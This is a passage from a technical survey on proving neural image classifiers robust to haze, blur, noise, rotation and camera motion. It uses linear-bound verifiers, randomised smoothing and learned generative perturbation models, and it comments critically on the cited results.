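For $c$ below 1, these contrast proofs are also haze proofs, because the formula is then the uniform blend with a haze strength of $1-c$ and a haze colour of 0.2585. The classifier therefore withstands dark grey haze up to a strength of 0.5 on at least 73.3% of the pictures. The result does not carry over to daytime fog, which is usually much brighter.

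Neither formula caps the pixel values. With $b = 0.5$, a pixel at 0.7 becomes 1.2, while a camera would record 1. The certificates apply to real pictures only if no pixel reaches the limits of the camera's range.

Independent noise was much harder to verify. When every pixel could vary by up to 0.05, Marabou certified 235 of 1,097 images, found counterexamples for 325 and left 537 undecided, even with up to 22,500 seconds per query.

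Elboher and colleagues combined five noise limits with six brightness limits, which makes 30 questions per picture. A proof for one limit covers every smaller one, and this property, called monotonicity, is also what makes bisection work. With two limits, a staircase-shaped boundary in the grid of questions separates the certified pairs from the failures, and the program only needs to follow that boundary. It deduced 59% of the answers without running the verifier. For contrast, which has only one parameter, bisection saved 62% of the runs.

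### Why Gaussian blur follows a curve

A blur averages neighbouring pixels with a grid of weights, the kernel. In a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$, the kind in DeepCert's tests, a pixel at distance $k$ has a weight proportional to $e^{-k^2/2\sigma^2}$, and dividing by the sum of the weights makes them add up to 1. For a one-dimensional kernel of five pixels, this gives:

| Width $\sigma$ | Centre | One pixel away | Two pixels away |
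|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.106 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.403 | 0.244 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.222 | 0.152 |

As the blur width $\sigma$ grows, the kernel weight one pixel from the center rises and then falls, while the weight two pixels away keeps rising. The blurred images therefore lie on a curve, so a verifier that accepts only linear formulas cannot take $\sigma$ as an input.

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, avoid the curve by fixing the strongest blur and fading towards it. If $P$ is the kernel of the full blur and $x * P$ is the fully blurred picture, their formula amounts to

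$$x' = (1-z)\,x + z\,(x * P), \qquad 0 \le z \le 1.$$

The blur has the same form as the haze blend, with the blurred picture in place of the haze colour. The paper's example is a diagonal motion blur over three pixels. As $z$ goes from 0 to 1, the weight of the centre pixel falls from 1 to 1/3 as $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}z$, and the weight of each of its two diagonal neighbours rises from 0 to 1/3 as $\tfrac{1}{3}z$. A program computes the blurred picture once and then proceeds as for haze.

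The formula produces a different set of images from a blur that gradually widens. Halfway to a Gaussian blur of width 2, the weights are 0.626 at the centre, 0.111 one pixel away and 0.076 two pixels away, which do not match any Gaussian. For motion blur, $z = 0.5$ corresponds to a camera that stays still for half the exposure and moves during the other half, which is plausible for a sudden jolt.

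Their largest network was ResNet18, with 11.7 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. Out of 50 correctly classified pictures, they certified:

| Kernel size | Largest strength | Box blur (equal weights) | Motion blur at 0° | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 32 | 42 | 46 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 46 | 45 | 46 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 10 | 19 | 40 |

Their verifier, Venus, found a counterexample for every picture it did not certify, so no query ran out of time. The low numbers in the bottom row therefore come from the network rather than from a weakness in the proof. A nine-pixel kernel spans more than a quarter of the picture's width, and a person might also struggle to recognize the blurred picture. The results also depended on the direction of the blur. Full-strength motion blur over nine pixels left 36 of 45 queries about handwritten digits certified at 90 degrees, but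 only 13 at 135 degrees.

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed published an earlier alternative, an interval method, in 2022. As Brückner and Lomuscio describe it, the method finds the darkest and brightest values in each pixel's neighbourhood and lets the pixel take any value in between, independently of the other pixels. This covers every blur of a given size at once, but it also covers many other images. With a neighbourhood of three by three pixels, every stroke up to two pixels wide can vanish and every gap up to two pixels wide can fill in, so a 3 can become an 8.

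Mziou-Sallami and Adjed certified at most 30% of pictures for small networks. When Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented the method, it certified none of the 197 queries on their four sets of networks. The verifier usually found a counterexample quickly, but these counterexamples can be pictures that no single blur produces.

The cross-fade formula could also handle a drop on the lens, which blurs only the part of the picture behind it. If the drop's position and shape are fixed, a verifier can apply the formula to those pixels alone, and the path stays straight. Mohapatra and colleagues need no bounds for a patch that hides part of the picture completely. A square patch in a 32-by-32-pixel picture has only about 33,000 combinations of whole-pixel position and size, so a program can try them all. The average limit for their traffic-sign network was a patch 2.7 pixels wide.

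### Blur and noise together

A shaking camera also has sensor noise. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, cover both effects in one proof with their tool VeriDou. They give every entry of the kernel its own variable $z_{ij}$ and every pixel value its own noise term $r$:

$$x' = x + \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,(x * U_{ij}) + r.$$

Here $U_{ij}$ is a kernel with a single 1 at position $(i,j)$, so $x * U_{ij}$ is a shifted copy of the image. Adding the noise after the blur keeps the formula linear, because no unknown multiplies another. It also matches a real camera, in which the optics blur the light before the sensor adds noise. The same order works for haze with sensor noise.

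Duong and colleagues ran 14,340 queries on networks with 270,000 to 3.8 million parameters, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Each query had 30 seconds. The verifier α,β-CROWN gave these results for 300 queries on motion blur at 0 degrees, with noise of up to 0.04 per pixel value in the last two rows:

| Allowed changes | Certified | Counterexample | Out of time |
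|---|---|---|---|
| Fade towards one blur | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Free kernel weights | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Free weights, noise on half of the pixel values | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| Free weights, noise on all pixel values | 50 | 206 | 44 |

The certified share falls from 56.3% to 16.7%. Counting every timed-out query in the last row as certified would raise its share only to 31.3%, so the short time limit does not explain the drop.

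Duong and colleagues conclude that networks which appear robust to one effect at a time can fail when effects combine. The warning is fair, but some drop was certain because a larger set of pictures can only contain more counterexamples. The formula also does not require the kernel weights to add up to 1, so the set includes pictures that are brighter or darker overall than any blur would make them. The results do not show how many of the counterexamples depend on this.

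Free weights are most useful when the direction of the camera shake is unknown. Fading towards blurs at 0, 15 and 30 degrees produces mixtures of those three blurs, but not a clean blur at 20 degrees. Duong and colleagues instead free every kernel entry that the blur line crosses as it turns from 0 to 30 degrees. For these kernels, α,β-CROWN certified 98 of 270 queries without noise, compared with 189 for the mixtures.

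### A network in place of the blur formula

Sometimes the blur formula is known but too complicated for a verifier. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *veriFIRE* with an airborne wildfire detector developed by Elbit Systems. A network in the detector compares two consecutive infrared pictures and gives a score for whether a fire has appeared. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, so its shape in the picture comes almost entirely from the blur of the sensor's optics. This blur differs slightly between sensors.

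The sensor's manufacturer supplies a simulation that turns the fire's position within the pixel $(x, y)$ and a blur width $\sigma$ into a 5 by 5 patch of brightness values. Multiplying the patch by the fire's intensity adds a fourth parameter. The simulation contains nonlinear operations that verifiers do not support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a second network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The verifier must prove that the score stays above the alarm threshold for all allowed values of the four parameters.

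Such a proof holds only for the blur the imitation produces. To extend it to the manufacturer's formula, an engineer would need to bound the difference between the imitation and the formula. The proof could then include that bound as a small noise allowance on each of the 25 values.

Refaeli and colleagues also checked a simpler requirement, that a stronger fire never lowers the score. With the background and the fire's shape fixed, intensity is a single linear parameter, and the verifier settled every query of this kind in under five minutes. The queries with four blur parameters were substantially harder.

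### Rotation and camera motion

Camera shake during the exposure blurs the picture, but a tilted or displaced camera can still take a sharp one. Rotating a picture moves brightness from one pixel to another, which is much harder to bound than a change of brightness in place. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a corner is about 22 pixels from the centre, so it moves by a full pixel every 2.6 degrees. The corner pixel can change from black to white within that rotation.

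Linear bounds handle camera motion badly. Suppose a bright dot moves across three pixels, from (1, 0, 0) through (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). The average of the first and last images is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which shows two faint dots and never occurs as the dot moves. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that a verifier that certifies a set of images with a single set of linear bounds also certifies every blend of those images. If the classifier assigns any blend to a different class, the proof must fail, however robust the classifier is to rotation. Uniform haze avoids this problem because any blend of two hazy images is itself a hazy image from the same range.

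Semantify-NN therefore cuts the range of rotation angles into slices of half a degree and divides each slice into 100 parts. It calculates the range of values each network unit can take in each part, merges the 100 ranges, and uses one set of linear bounds for the whole slice. This takes much less computation than a separate proof for every part. On the traffic-sign network, the average certified rotation rose from 0.041 degrees without splitting to 31.5 degrees, while a grid search found the first errors at 33.4 degrees on average. On two CIFAR-10 networks the gap remained large, with certified averages of 14.8 and 10.7 degrees and first errors at 37.5 and 30.8 degrees.

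Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend such proofs to a camera that turns or moves in three dimensions. They assume that everything relevant lies on a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a matrix that converts pixel positions in one view into positions in the other:

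$$H = K\left(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1}.$$

$R$ describes how the camera turns and $t$ how it shifts. The surface lies at distance $d$ and faces in direction $n$, and $K$ contains the focal length and the image centre. The calculation ends with a division by depth, which produces the perspective effect. If the camera only turns, $t$ is zero and $d$ and $n$ disappear from the formula, so the scene does not have to be flat.

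For every pixel, the new value follows a bumpy curve as the camera turns. Durand and colleagues first sample the curve and fit straight lines above and below it. These lines may still cut through the curve between samples, so the next step calculates the largest possible error. If a function $J$ can change by at most $L$ per degree, then between two samples that lie $w$ degrees apart it cannot exceed

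$$\frac{J_1 + J_2}{2} + \frac{L\,w}{2}.$$

Here $J$ is the amount by which a line cuts into the curve. The program splits the intervals until it has found the maximum of $J$ to within 0.01, then shifts the lines by that maximum. The shifted lines are valid bounds for every angle and are then passed to the verifier Venus.

The test used 100 pictures from each of three datasets and networks from the verification competition. These are the shares certified for turns from 0 to 5 degrees:

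| Turn | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (within the picture plane) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Shifts of up to one metre gave certified shares between 21% and 83% on the digits and CIFAR-10, and again 0% on the traffic signs. Durand and colleagues attribute the zeros to fragile networks, but Venus timed out on 178 of the 600 traffic-sign queries, so the networks could still be robust on up to 30% of them. If these are the binarised networks that every program also failed on in the 2026 competition, the jumps in their units are part of the difficulty. Yaw would also affect a real sign reader less than this test suggests, because it mainly moves the sign sideways, and cropping around the detected sign would undo most of that movement.

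The certified share also falls as the range widens. For yaw on the digits, it was 76% up to 1 degree, 25% up to 5 degrees and zero up to 10 degrees. Each figure comes from a single proof over the whole range. Durand and colleagues describe input splitting as the usual remedy.

They also examined a classifier for pilots that detects whether the runway is visible. They certified 16% of test pictures for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for turns of 1 degree. A sideways shift of 10 cm would move a point 500 m away by less than one pixel unless the camera's focal length were at least 5,000 pixels, so the low share for shifts may be partly due to loose bounds.

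### What makes an effect easy to certify

The number of undecided queries is a better guide to how hard an effect is to prove than the certified share, which also falls when the network is fragile. This is especially true when comparing effects on the same network. Marabou settled every query about the Airbus classifier for contrast changes up to 0.6, which involve one parameter, but left almost half undecided for noise of 0.05 on 1,024 pixels. VeriDou shows the same pattern in a test with randomly chosen kernels, where α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 87 of 300 queries with 20% of the kernel entries free to vary and on 168 with all entries free.

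For an effect with a single parameter, the shape of the path through the space of pictures matters more than the way the formula is written. The contrast formula that Paterson and colleagues tested divides by $1-\varepsilon$, so it looks nonlinear. Setting $c = 1/(1-\varepsilon)$ turns the part inside the limits at 0 and 1 into

$$\frac{x - 0.5\,\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} = 0.5 + c\,(x - 0.5),$$

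which is the Airbus formula with $\mu = 0.5$. A verifier can take $c$ as its input and represent the limits with ReLUs. A contrast strength of 0.5 simply becomes $c = 2$. No such substitution straightens a Gaussian blur over five or more pixels, because its weights do not rise and fall together.

If the path is curved, its smoothness determines how much splitting helps. Halving a piece of a smooth curve cuts its largest distance from a straight line to about a quarter. At a kink, halving cuts that distance only to half, and at a jump it doesn't help. The difference can be large. On the traffic-sign network, Semantify-NN without splitting certified saturation changes up to 86% of the average change that first caused an error, but rotations only up to 0.1%.

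Gamma-encoded haze and haze that thickens with distance each follow a smooth one-parameter curve, so they should be much closer to saturation than to rotation. Raindrops and snowflakes that move across the picture are more like rotation.

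## Statistical guarantees from randomised smoothing

Marabou, CROWN and similar verifiers analyse a network's calculations layer by layer, which limits the networks they can handle. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's predictions for randomly altered copies of an image. It uses only these predictions, so it works with networks of any size or design.

### From votes to a radius

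The basic version adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. To certify one picture, a program follows these steps:

1. It runs the network on a small batch of noisy copies and takes the most common answer as the majority class.
2. It draws a second, larger batch and counts the votes for that class. Using new copies keeps the choice of class from biasing the count.
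3. From the count, it calculates a lower limit $p_A$ on the class's true share of the vote. The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions.
4. It converts $p_A$ into a distance within which the vote cannot change.

Cohen and colleagues proved the formula for the last step:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $p_B$ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. Programs often set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

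Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and the network classifies 990 of 1,000 noisy copies of an image as "30". At 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 0.976. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.976)$ is about 1.98, the majority vote stays at "30" for every image within a Euclidean distance of $0.25 \times 1.98 \approx 0.49$ of the original.

The proof looks for the worst network that could have produced the observed vote. Changing the picture by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The correct class loses the most votes if the network's answer changes at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, and its share then falls to

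$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

which reaches one half at the distance $R$. Because such a network could exist, the vote share alone cannot justify a larger radius.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because a sample cannot rule out rare errors. At 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote of 1,000 samples gives a radius of $2.46\,\sigma$, and one of 100,000 samples gives $3.81\,\sigma$.

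On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. Neither radius is large enough for haze. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these typically differ from the haze colour by 0.4, solid haze is about 155 away from the clear picture, and a radius of 3.0 covers haze strengths only up to 0.019. For a sign at 40 m, that strength corresponds to a visibility of about 6 km.

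### Noise on the parameters

Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *TSS* by randomising the parameters of a transformation instead of the pixels. Their program shifts the brightness of each copy by a random amount to certify brightness changes, and blurs each copy by a random amount to certify blur.

The earlier argument carries over if applying the transformation twice has the same effect as applying it once with another parameter. TSS calls such transformations resolvable. For example, brightening a picture by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it by 0.3. The random copies of a brightened picture are therefore copies of the original with shifted parameters, and the certified brightness change is again $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The number of pixels no longer matters because $\sigma$ now measures brightness. With $\sigma = 0.4$, a certificate for changes up to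 0.4 needs just over 84% of the vote.

Gaussian blur is also resolvable, although its path through the space of pictures is curved. Blurs of width 3 and 4 combine into a blur of width 5, because the squared widths add up. (The proof treats the picture as continuous, so on a pixel grid this is only approximately true.) Squared widths cannot be negative, so TSS draws them from an exponential distribution. If its mean is $\mu$, the vote is stable for squared widths up to

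$$-\mu \ln(2 - 2p_A).$$

If the smoothing distribution has a mean of 10, the top class must receive at least 98.6% of the votes to certify blurs up to 6 pixels wide. Lowering the mean to 5 raises this threshold to 99.96%, and TSS certified none of its ImageNet test images at that setting.

Rotation is not resolvable because each turn interpolates between pixels, so two turns of 15 degrees give a slightly different picture from one turn of 30. For such transformations, TSS uses pixel noise again. It calculates a certified radius around the picture at each of many sampled angles, then bounds how far the picture at any angle in between can be from the nearest sample. If this bound is smaller than every radius, the certificates together cover the whole range.

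Li and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet pictures:

| Change | Limit | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the vote on unaltered pictures | Accuracy of an ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 72.2% | 18.4% |
| Contrast | ±40% | 63.6% | 71.4% | not reported |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 61.4% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | width 6 pixels | 51.6% | 59.2% | 8.2% |
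| Rotation | ±30 degrees | 30.4% | 46.2% | 37.0% |

The ordinary network labels 74.4% of unaltered pictures correctly, so voting lowers accuracy only a little for brightness and contrast but much more for blur and rotation. The last column overstates the benefit of voting itself, because TSS also trains its networks on randomly altered pictures. With only 500 test pictures, the margin of sampling error in each certified share is about 6 percentage points by Hoeffding's inequality.

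### Haze as contrast and brightness

The result for joint contrast and brightness changes also applies to haze. TSS writes this transformation as

$$x' = e^{k}(x + b),$$

where $k$ sets the contrast and $b$ the brightness. Uniform haze is $(1-\varepsilon)x + \varepsilon C$, and for a grey haze colour $C$ is the same in all three colour channels. The two formulas agree if

$$k = \ln(1-\varepsilon), \qquad b = \frac{\varepsilon C}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

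The shift $b$ is larger than $\varepsilon C$ because the contrast scaling that follows shrinks it. For example, haze of strength 0.2 and colour 0.8 has $k = -0.223$ and $b = 0.2$. A pixel at 0.5 becomes $0.8 \times (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.56$, which equals the haze blend, $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.8$.

As haze thickens, $k$ and $b$ both move steadily away from zero. A certified rectangle of contrast and brightness values that contains the thickest haze therefore contains all thinner haze of the same colour.

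The amount of haze in the ±40% rectangle depends on which formula its limits refer to. The TSS tables state them for $x' = (1+c)\,x + b$, the form also used in Semantify-NN. In that form, the rectangle contains every shade of grey haze up to a strength of 0.4. If the limits instead refer to the form with $e^k$, white haze reaches the brightness limit at a strength of 0.286. In both forms, the certified accuracy of 61.4% holds for all grey haze up to a strength of 0.28, which corresponds to a visibility of about 365 m for an object at 40 m.

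A program can also check the haze curve directly, without certifying a whole rectangle. If the noise on $k$ and $b$ has standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\tau$, the TSS condition becomes

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}{\sigma}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\varepsilon C}{\tau}\right)^2} < \Phi^{-1}(p'),$$

$$p' = 2\,\Phi\left((1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\tfrac{1+p_A}{2}\right)\right) - 1.$$

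The reduced share $p'$ allows for the fact that lowering the contrast also shrinks the random brightness shifts.

For the same example with both noise levels at 0.4, as in the ImageNet test, the left side is 0.69. The share $p'$ must then exceed 0.754, which requires $p_A$, the correct class's share of the vote, to exceed 0.853. Above that threshold, the certificate covers every haze strength up to 0.2 and every grey from black to 0.8.

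Certifying robustness to thicker haze quickly becomes impractical at this noise level. A haze strength of 0.5 would need 99.9995% of the vote, and establishing that share takes more than 1.3 million copies, all classified the same way. Raising both noise levels to 0.6 lowers the requirement to 99.93%, but the network then has to classify more heavily distorted copies.

### Random haze as the noise

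Haze is itself resolvable, so a program can use random haze directly. When two layers of the same colour combine, their transmissions multiply, and the values of $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ therefore add up. Exponential noise with a mean of 1 on this quantity spreads the random haze strengths evenly between 0 and 1. The TSS condition for exponential noise then simplifies to

$$\varepsilon < 2p_A - 1.$$

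The copies of a clear picture have transmissions spread evenly from 0 to 1, while those of a picture with haze $\varepsilon$ are spread evenly from 0 to $1-\varepsilon$. In the worst case, all the network's errors fall in the second range and make up a share $(1-p_A)/(1-\varepsilon)$ of the hazy picture's copies. The correct class therefore keeps its majority as long as that share is below one half.

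A certificate up to 0.5 therefore needs only 75% of the vote. This figure can't be compared directly with the 99.9995% above, because the copies now include almost solid haze, on which any network will fail. But a network that classifies a sign correctly in haze up to a strength of 0.8 and fails beyond it would give the correct class 80% of the vote, enough for a certificate up to nearly 0.6.

The same condition holds for coloured haze, gamma-encoded haze and haze that thickens with distance, provided the haze colour and the distances are fixed. In each case, the transmissions still multiply at every pixel. A verifier that uses linear bounds has to bound gamma-encoded and distance-dependent haze over short intervals, but smoothing needs no approximation. The TSS experiments do not include random haze.

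### Later methods

Hao, Ying and colleagues extended smoothing to more complicated transformations in *GSmooth* (2022). Korzh, Pautov and colleagues write in *General Lipschitz* (2024) that GSmooth needs a second network to imitate the transformation and does not scale to large datasets. However, their own comparison includes ImageNet results for GSmooth.

Korzh and colleagues group *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2022) with methods that estimate how likely a model is to fail when the parameters of an attack vary. For haze, this is a weaker claim than a certificate. If haze strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, a model with a failure probability below 1% could still fail at every strength in a range almost 0.005 wide.

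General Lipschitz certifies the vote along a curve of parameter values. It calculates how fast the correct class's vote share can fall as the parameters change, adds up the possible losses along the curve, and checks whether that class still has a majority at the end. This suits haze, which traces a curve in the plane of contrast and brightness as it varies.

Korzh and colleagues compared certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures, using 1,000 random copies of each. Brightness could shift by up to 0.4 and contrast could vary between 0.6 and 1.4 times the original:

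| Change | General Lipschitz | TSS | GSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Contrast | 68% | not reported | 67% |
| Contrast and brightness | 62% | 59% | 62% |
| Gaussian blur | 59% | 59% | 0% |

A one-point lead amounts to five pictures, so the methods are nearly equal on brightness and contrast. General Lipschitz has a clearer advantage when brightness changes are combined with sideways shifts, where it certified 46% of pictures, compared with 2% for TSS. When contrast changes were added, General Lipschitz certified only 6%, even though the limits on the changes were smaller.

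For many transformations, General Lipschitz uses random samples to estimate the possible loss of votes. Korzh and colleagues show that the estimates barely change with more samples, but a strict guarantee would have to bound the remaining error, because the stated 99.9% confidence covers only the count of votes.

Neither TSS nor General Lipschitz certifies robustness to fog, rain or snow. Li and colleagues tested a TSS network on the most severe level of ImageNet-C, which includes fog, snow and frost. It labelled 21.9% of the pictures correctly, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method that mixes altered copies of each picture. These test scores are averages over all types of damage and provide no guarantee for fog.

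*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists many other variants of smoothing, including several for 3D point clouds from laser scanners. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) adds the noise to the numbers from which an image generator builds a picture.

### What the vote guarantees

A certificate for the vote does not guarantee that the network alone is correct. Suppose a network misreads a sign at haze strengths between 0.07 and 0.15 and again above 0.9. With evenly spread random haze, it classifies 82% of the copies correctly, and 100,000 copies are enough to certify the vote up to a strength of about 0.63. A car that runs the network only once per picture would still misread the sign at a strength of 0.1, which is within the certified range.

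The vote can also fail at haze strengths where the network alone succeeds. If a network classifies a sign correctly at every strength up to 0.9, the vote with random haze is correct only up to 0.8, because every copy has more haze than the original picture. The formula gives the same limit, $2 \times 0.9 - 1 = 0.8$, so in this case the certificate is as large as it can be.

The certificate also applies to a vote over infinitely many copies of the image, while a car can use only a limited number. Near the end of the certified range, the correct class may have only a slim majority. In the example with a limit of 0.8, its share at a haze strength of 0.78 is about 55%, so the correct class would fail to win a majority of 100 copies about one time in five. A reliable vote there needs more copies, or the option to give no answer when the result is close.

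The network also has to classify the random copies well. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the often poor accuracy of smoothed classifiers to networks that are not robust to Gaussian noise. Training on noisy images helps, and a method that takes a majority vote over copies with random haze would similarly need a network trained on hazy images.

Certification takes far more computation than ordinary classification. TSS used 100,000 copies per picture for brightness, contrast and blur. Certifying one ImageNet picture for contrast and brightness took an average of 326 seconds on one graphics processor, and for rotation it took 39 minutes. General Lipschitz used 1,000 copies. After 170 seconds of preparation, it took about 1,350 seconds to certify 500 pictures for contrast and brightness, or 2.7 seconds each.

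For uniform haze and a small ReLU network, an exact method such as ExactLine is better. It typically needs fewer network evaluations than smoothing with 100,000 votes, and its guarantee applies to the network itself and does not depend on sampling. Smoothing is more useful for networks too large for exact proofs and for formulas with several parameters. Input splitting needs more pieces as parameters are added, whereas the number of votes can stay the same. The share of images certified may still fall sharply, as it did for General Lipschitz with three combined changes.

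## Proofs over weather learned from data

Nearly every proof described so far starts from a hand-written formula. Wu and colleagues argue that simple equations often cannot describe the changes that matter in practice, such as how a street sign looks in varying amounts of snow. The snow formula in ImageNet-C does not model snow settling on the sign.

One alternative is to train a network on pairs of clear and altered images until it can produce the alteration itself. A verifier must then prove that the classifier is right on every image this network can generate within a stated limit.

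### A network that generates the weather

The generating network is part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which Wong and Kolter had proposed for this purpose in 2020. A CVAE describes the difference between a clear picture $x$ and its altered version $\tilde{x}$ with a short list of numbers, the latent code. It consists of three networks:

- The encoder receives both pictures and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code.
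- The decoder $G$ receives the clear picture and a code drawn at random from that distribution, and outputs an altered picture.
- The prior network receives only the clear picture and predicts which codes to expect.

Training reduces the squared difference between the decoder's output and $\tilde{x}$. It also penalises the KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's prediction. Without this penalty, the codes of real alterations could lie anywhere, and nobody would know which codes to include in a proof.

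Once training is complete, the encoder is no longer needed. For a clear picture $x$, the prior network supplies a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for each number in the code, and the perturbation set is

$$S(x) = \{\,G(x,\ \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) : \lVert z \rVert \le \delta\,\}.$$

Each $z$ in the ball of radius $\delta$ gives one altered picture, so a larger $\delta$ gives a larger set of pictures. Wu and colleagues join the decoder to the classifier and verify the two as one network. Because $x$ is fixed, the only inputs are the numbers in $z$, just as haze strength is the only input in a haze query.

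The decoder that models the weather takes a code of eight numbers and has 4,096 ReLUs and 3,072 output units. The CIFAR-10 classifiers it feeds are tiny, with fewer than 1,000 ReLUs each, so most of the units that the verifier has to analyse belong to the weather model.

### When the learned set contains the real change

A certificate over $S(x)$ is useful only if the set contains something close to the real altered picture. Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained CVAE has this property. Suppose the decoder's squared error for a pair of pictures, averaged over the encoder's codes, is at most $E$. Let $r$ be the radius of a ball that holds a share $q$ of a standard normal distribution with as many dimensions as the code. Then some $z$ of length at most

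$$B\,r + \sqrt{K}$$

produces a picture with a squared error of at most $E/q$. Here $K$ limits the mismatch between the encoder and the prior network, and $B$ is a constant that approaches 1 as $K$ approaches zero.

The proof uses the fact that if every code in a region with probability $q$ had an error above $E/q$, the average error would exceed $E$. At least one code within $r$ of the encoder's mean, measured in the encoder's standard deviations, must therefore have an error of at most $E/q$. The other terms convert this distance into one from the prior network's mean.

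The guarantee therefore requires a low reconstruction error, a small mismatch and a large enough ball. Wong and Kolter caution that real autoencoders may never reach the ideal limit of reconstruction error and mismatch. Wu and colleagues cite the theorem to support their approach, but the balls in their proofs are too small for it to help. In eight dimensions, half of a normal distribution lies more than 2.7 from the centre, but their largest $\delta$ is 0.5. A ball of that radius holds about one part in 109,000 of the distribution, so even with no mismatch the theorem allows an error about 109,000 times as large as $E$. If $\delta$ instead limits each number in the code separately, the factor is still about 2,200.

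*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the framework and repeats the claim that generative models can provably capture distribution shifts, but the theorem does not support that claim for balls as small as these.

The theorem also does not keep unrealistic pictures out of the set. Wong and Kolter give the example that a function with a tall, narrow spike can have an average close to zero and a huge maximum. Similarly, a decoder with a small average error can produce nonsense for a few codes. Certificates remain valid when the set includes such pictures, though a true claim about real weather may become impossible to prove. Missing pictures are more dangerous because they leave real weather uncovered.

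Wong and Kolter use a much larger radius in their own experiments, that of the smallest ball containing the mean codes of all pairs in a separate validation set. For 12 kinds of synthetic damage to CIFAR-10 pictures, including fog, frost and snow, this radius is 28. The nearest generated picture then differs from the real altered one by a mean squared error of about 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical error of 0.07, or 18 of the 255 brightness steps.

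In this model, a ball of radius 5 around the centre contains all the motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost and snow. Wong and Kolter certified their classifiers with randomised smoothing, adding the noise to the code instead of the pixels. The best setting certified 39.4% of test pictures at a radius of 3.9, which allows for blur and compression but not weather, and none at 10.2.

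### Repairing the bounds on sigmoid units

The output layer of Wu and colleagues' decoder uses the sigmoid function,

$$\rho(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v}},$$

which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Splitting a ReLU into two cases makes it linear, but a sigmoid is curved throughout, so no finite number of cases is enough.

In 2022, the verifiers that accepted sigmoids enclosed each one between straight lines and did not tighten the lines if the proof failed. Splitting the input range would tighten them, but dividing the ranges of eight inputs into ten parts each gives 100 million pieces. Replacing every sigmoid with many short line segments from the start also takes a lot of computation, because a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture requires 3,072 sigmoids.

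Wu and colleagues add detail only where a failed proof shows that it is needed:

1. CROWN's method encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines.
2. Marabou searches for a counterexample, and each sigmoid's output may take any value between its lines.
3. If no counterexample exists, the certificate holds for the real network, because the lines enclose the real curve.
4. If Marabou finds one, the program compares every sigmoid's output with the true value. If all of them match, the counterexample is genuine.
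5. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. The program adds tighter limits to some of the sigmoids with wrong values and returns to step 2.

Suppose the input of one sigmoid can range from 0 to 4, so its output ranges from 0.50 to 0.98. The straight line between these endpoints is the lower limit on the output. At an input of 1, this line is at 0.62, while the true output is 0.73. Marabou might therefore return a counterexample in which the input is 1 and the output is 0.63.

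The repair replaces the lower line with two segments that meet on the curve where the error occurred, one from (0, 0.50) to (1, 0.73) and the other from there to (4, 0.98). The curve bends downwards over this range, so it stays above both segments, and the false value of 0.63 is now below the limit. The new limit is also tighter elsewhere. At an input of 2, where the true value is 0.88, it rises from 0.74 to 0.81. Where the sigmoid bends the other way, the segments must have different slopes. Wu and colleagues prove that two segments are always enough to exclude a false value.

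The two-segment limit has a kink, like a ReLU, so Marabou can handle it by splitting cases. To keep the number of cases down, the program adds at most 30 such limits in the first round and doubles that maximum in each later round. The method is sound, but it may not finish, because each round removes one spurious counterexample and others may remain.

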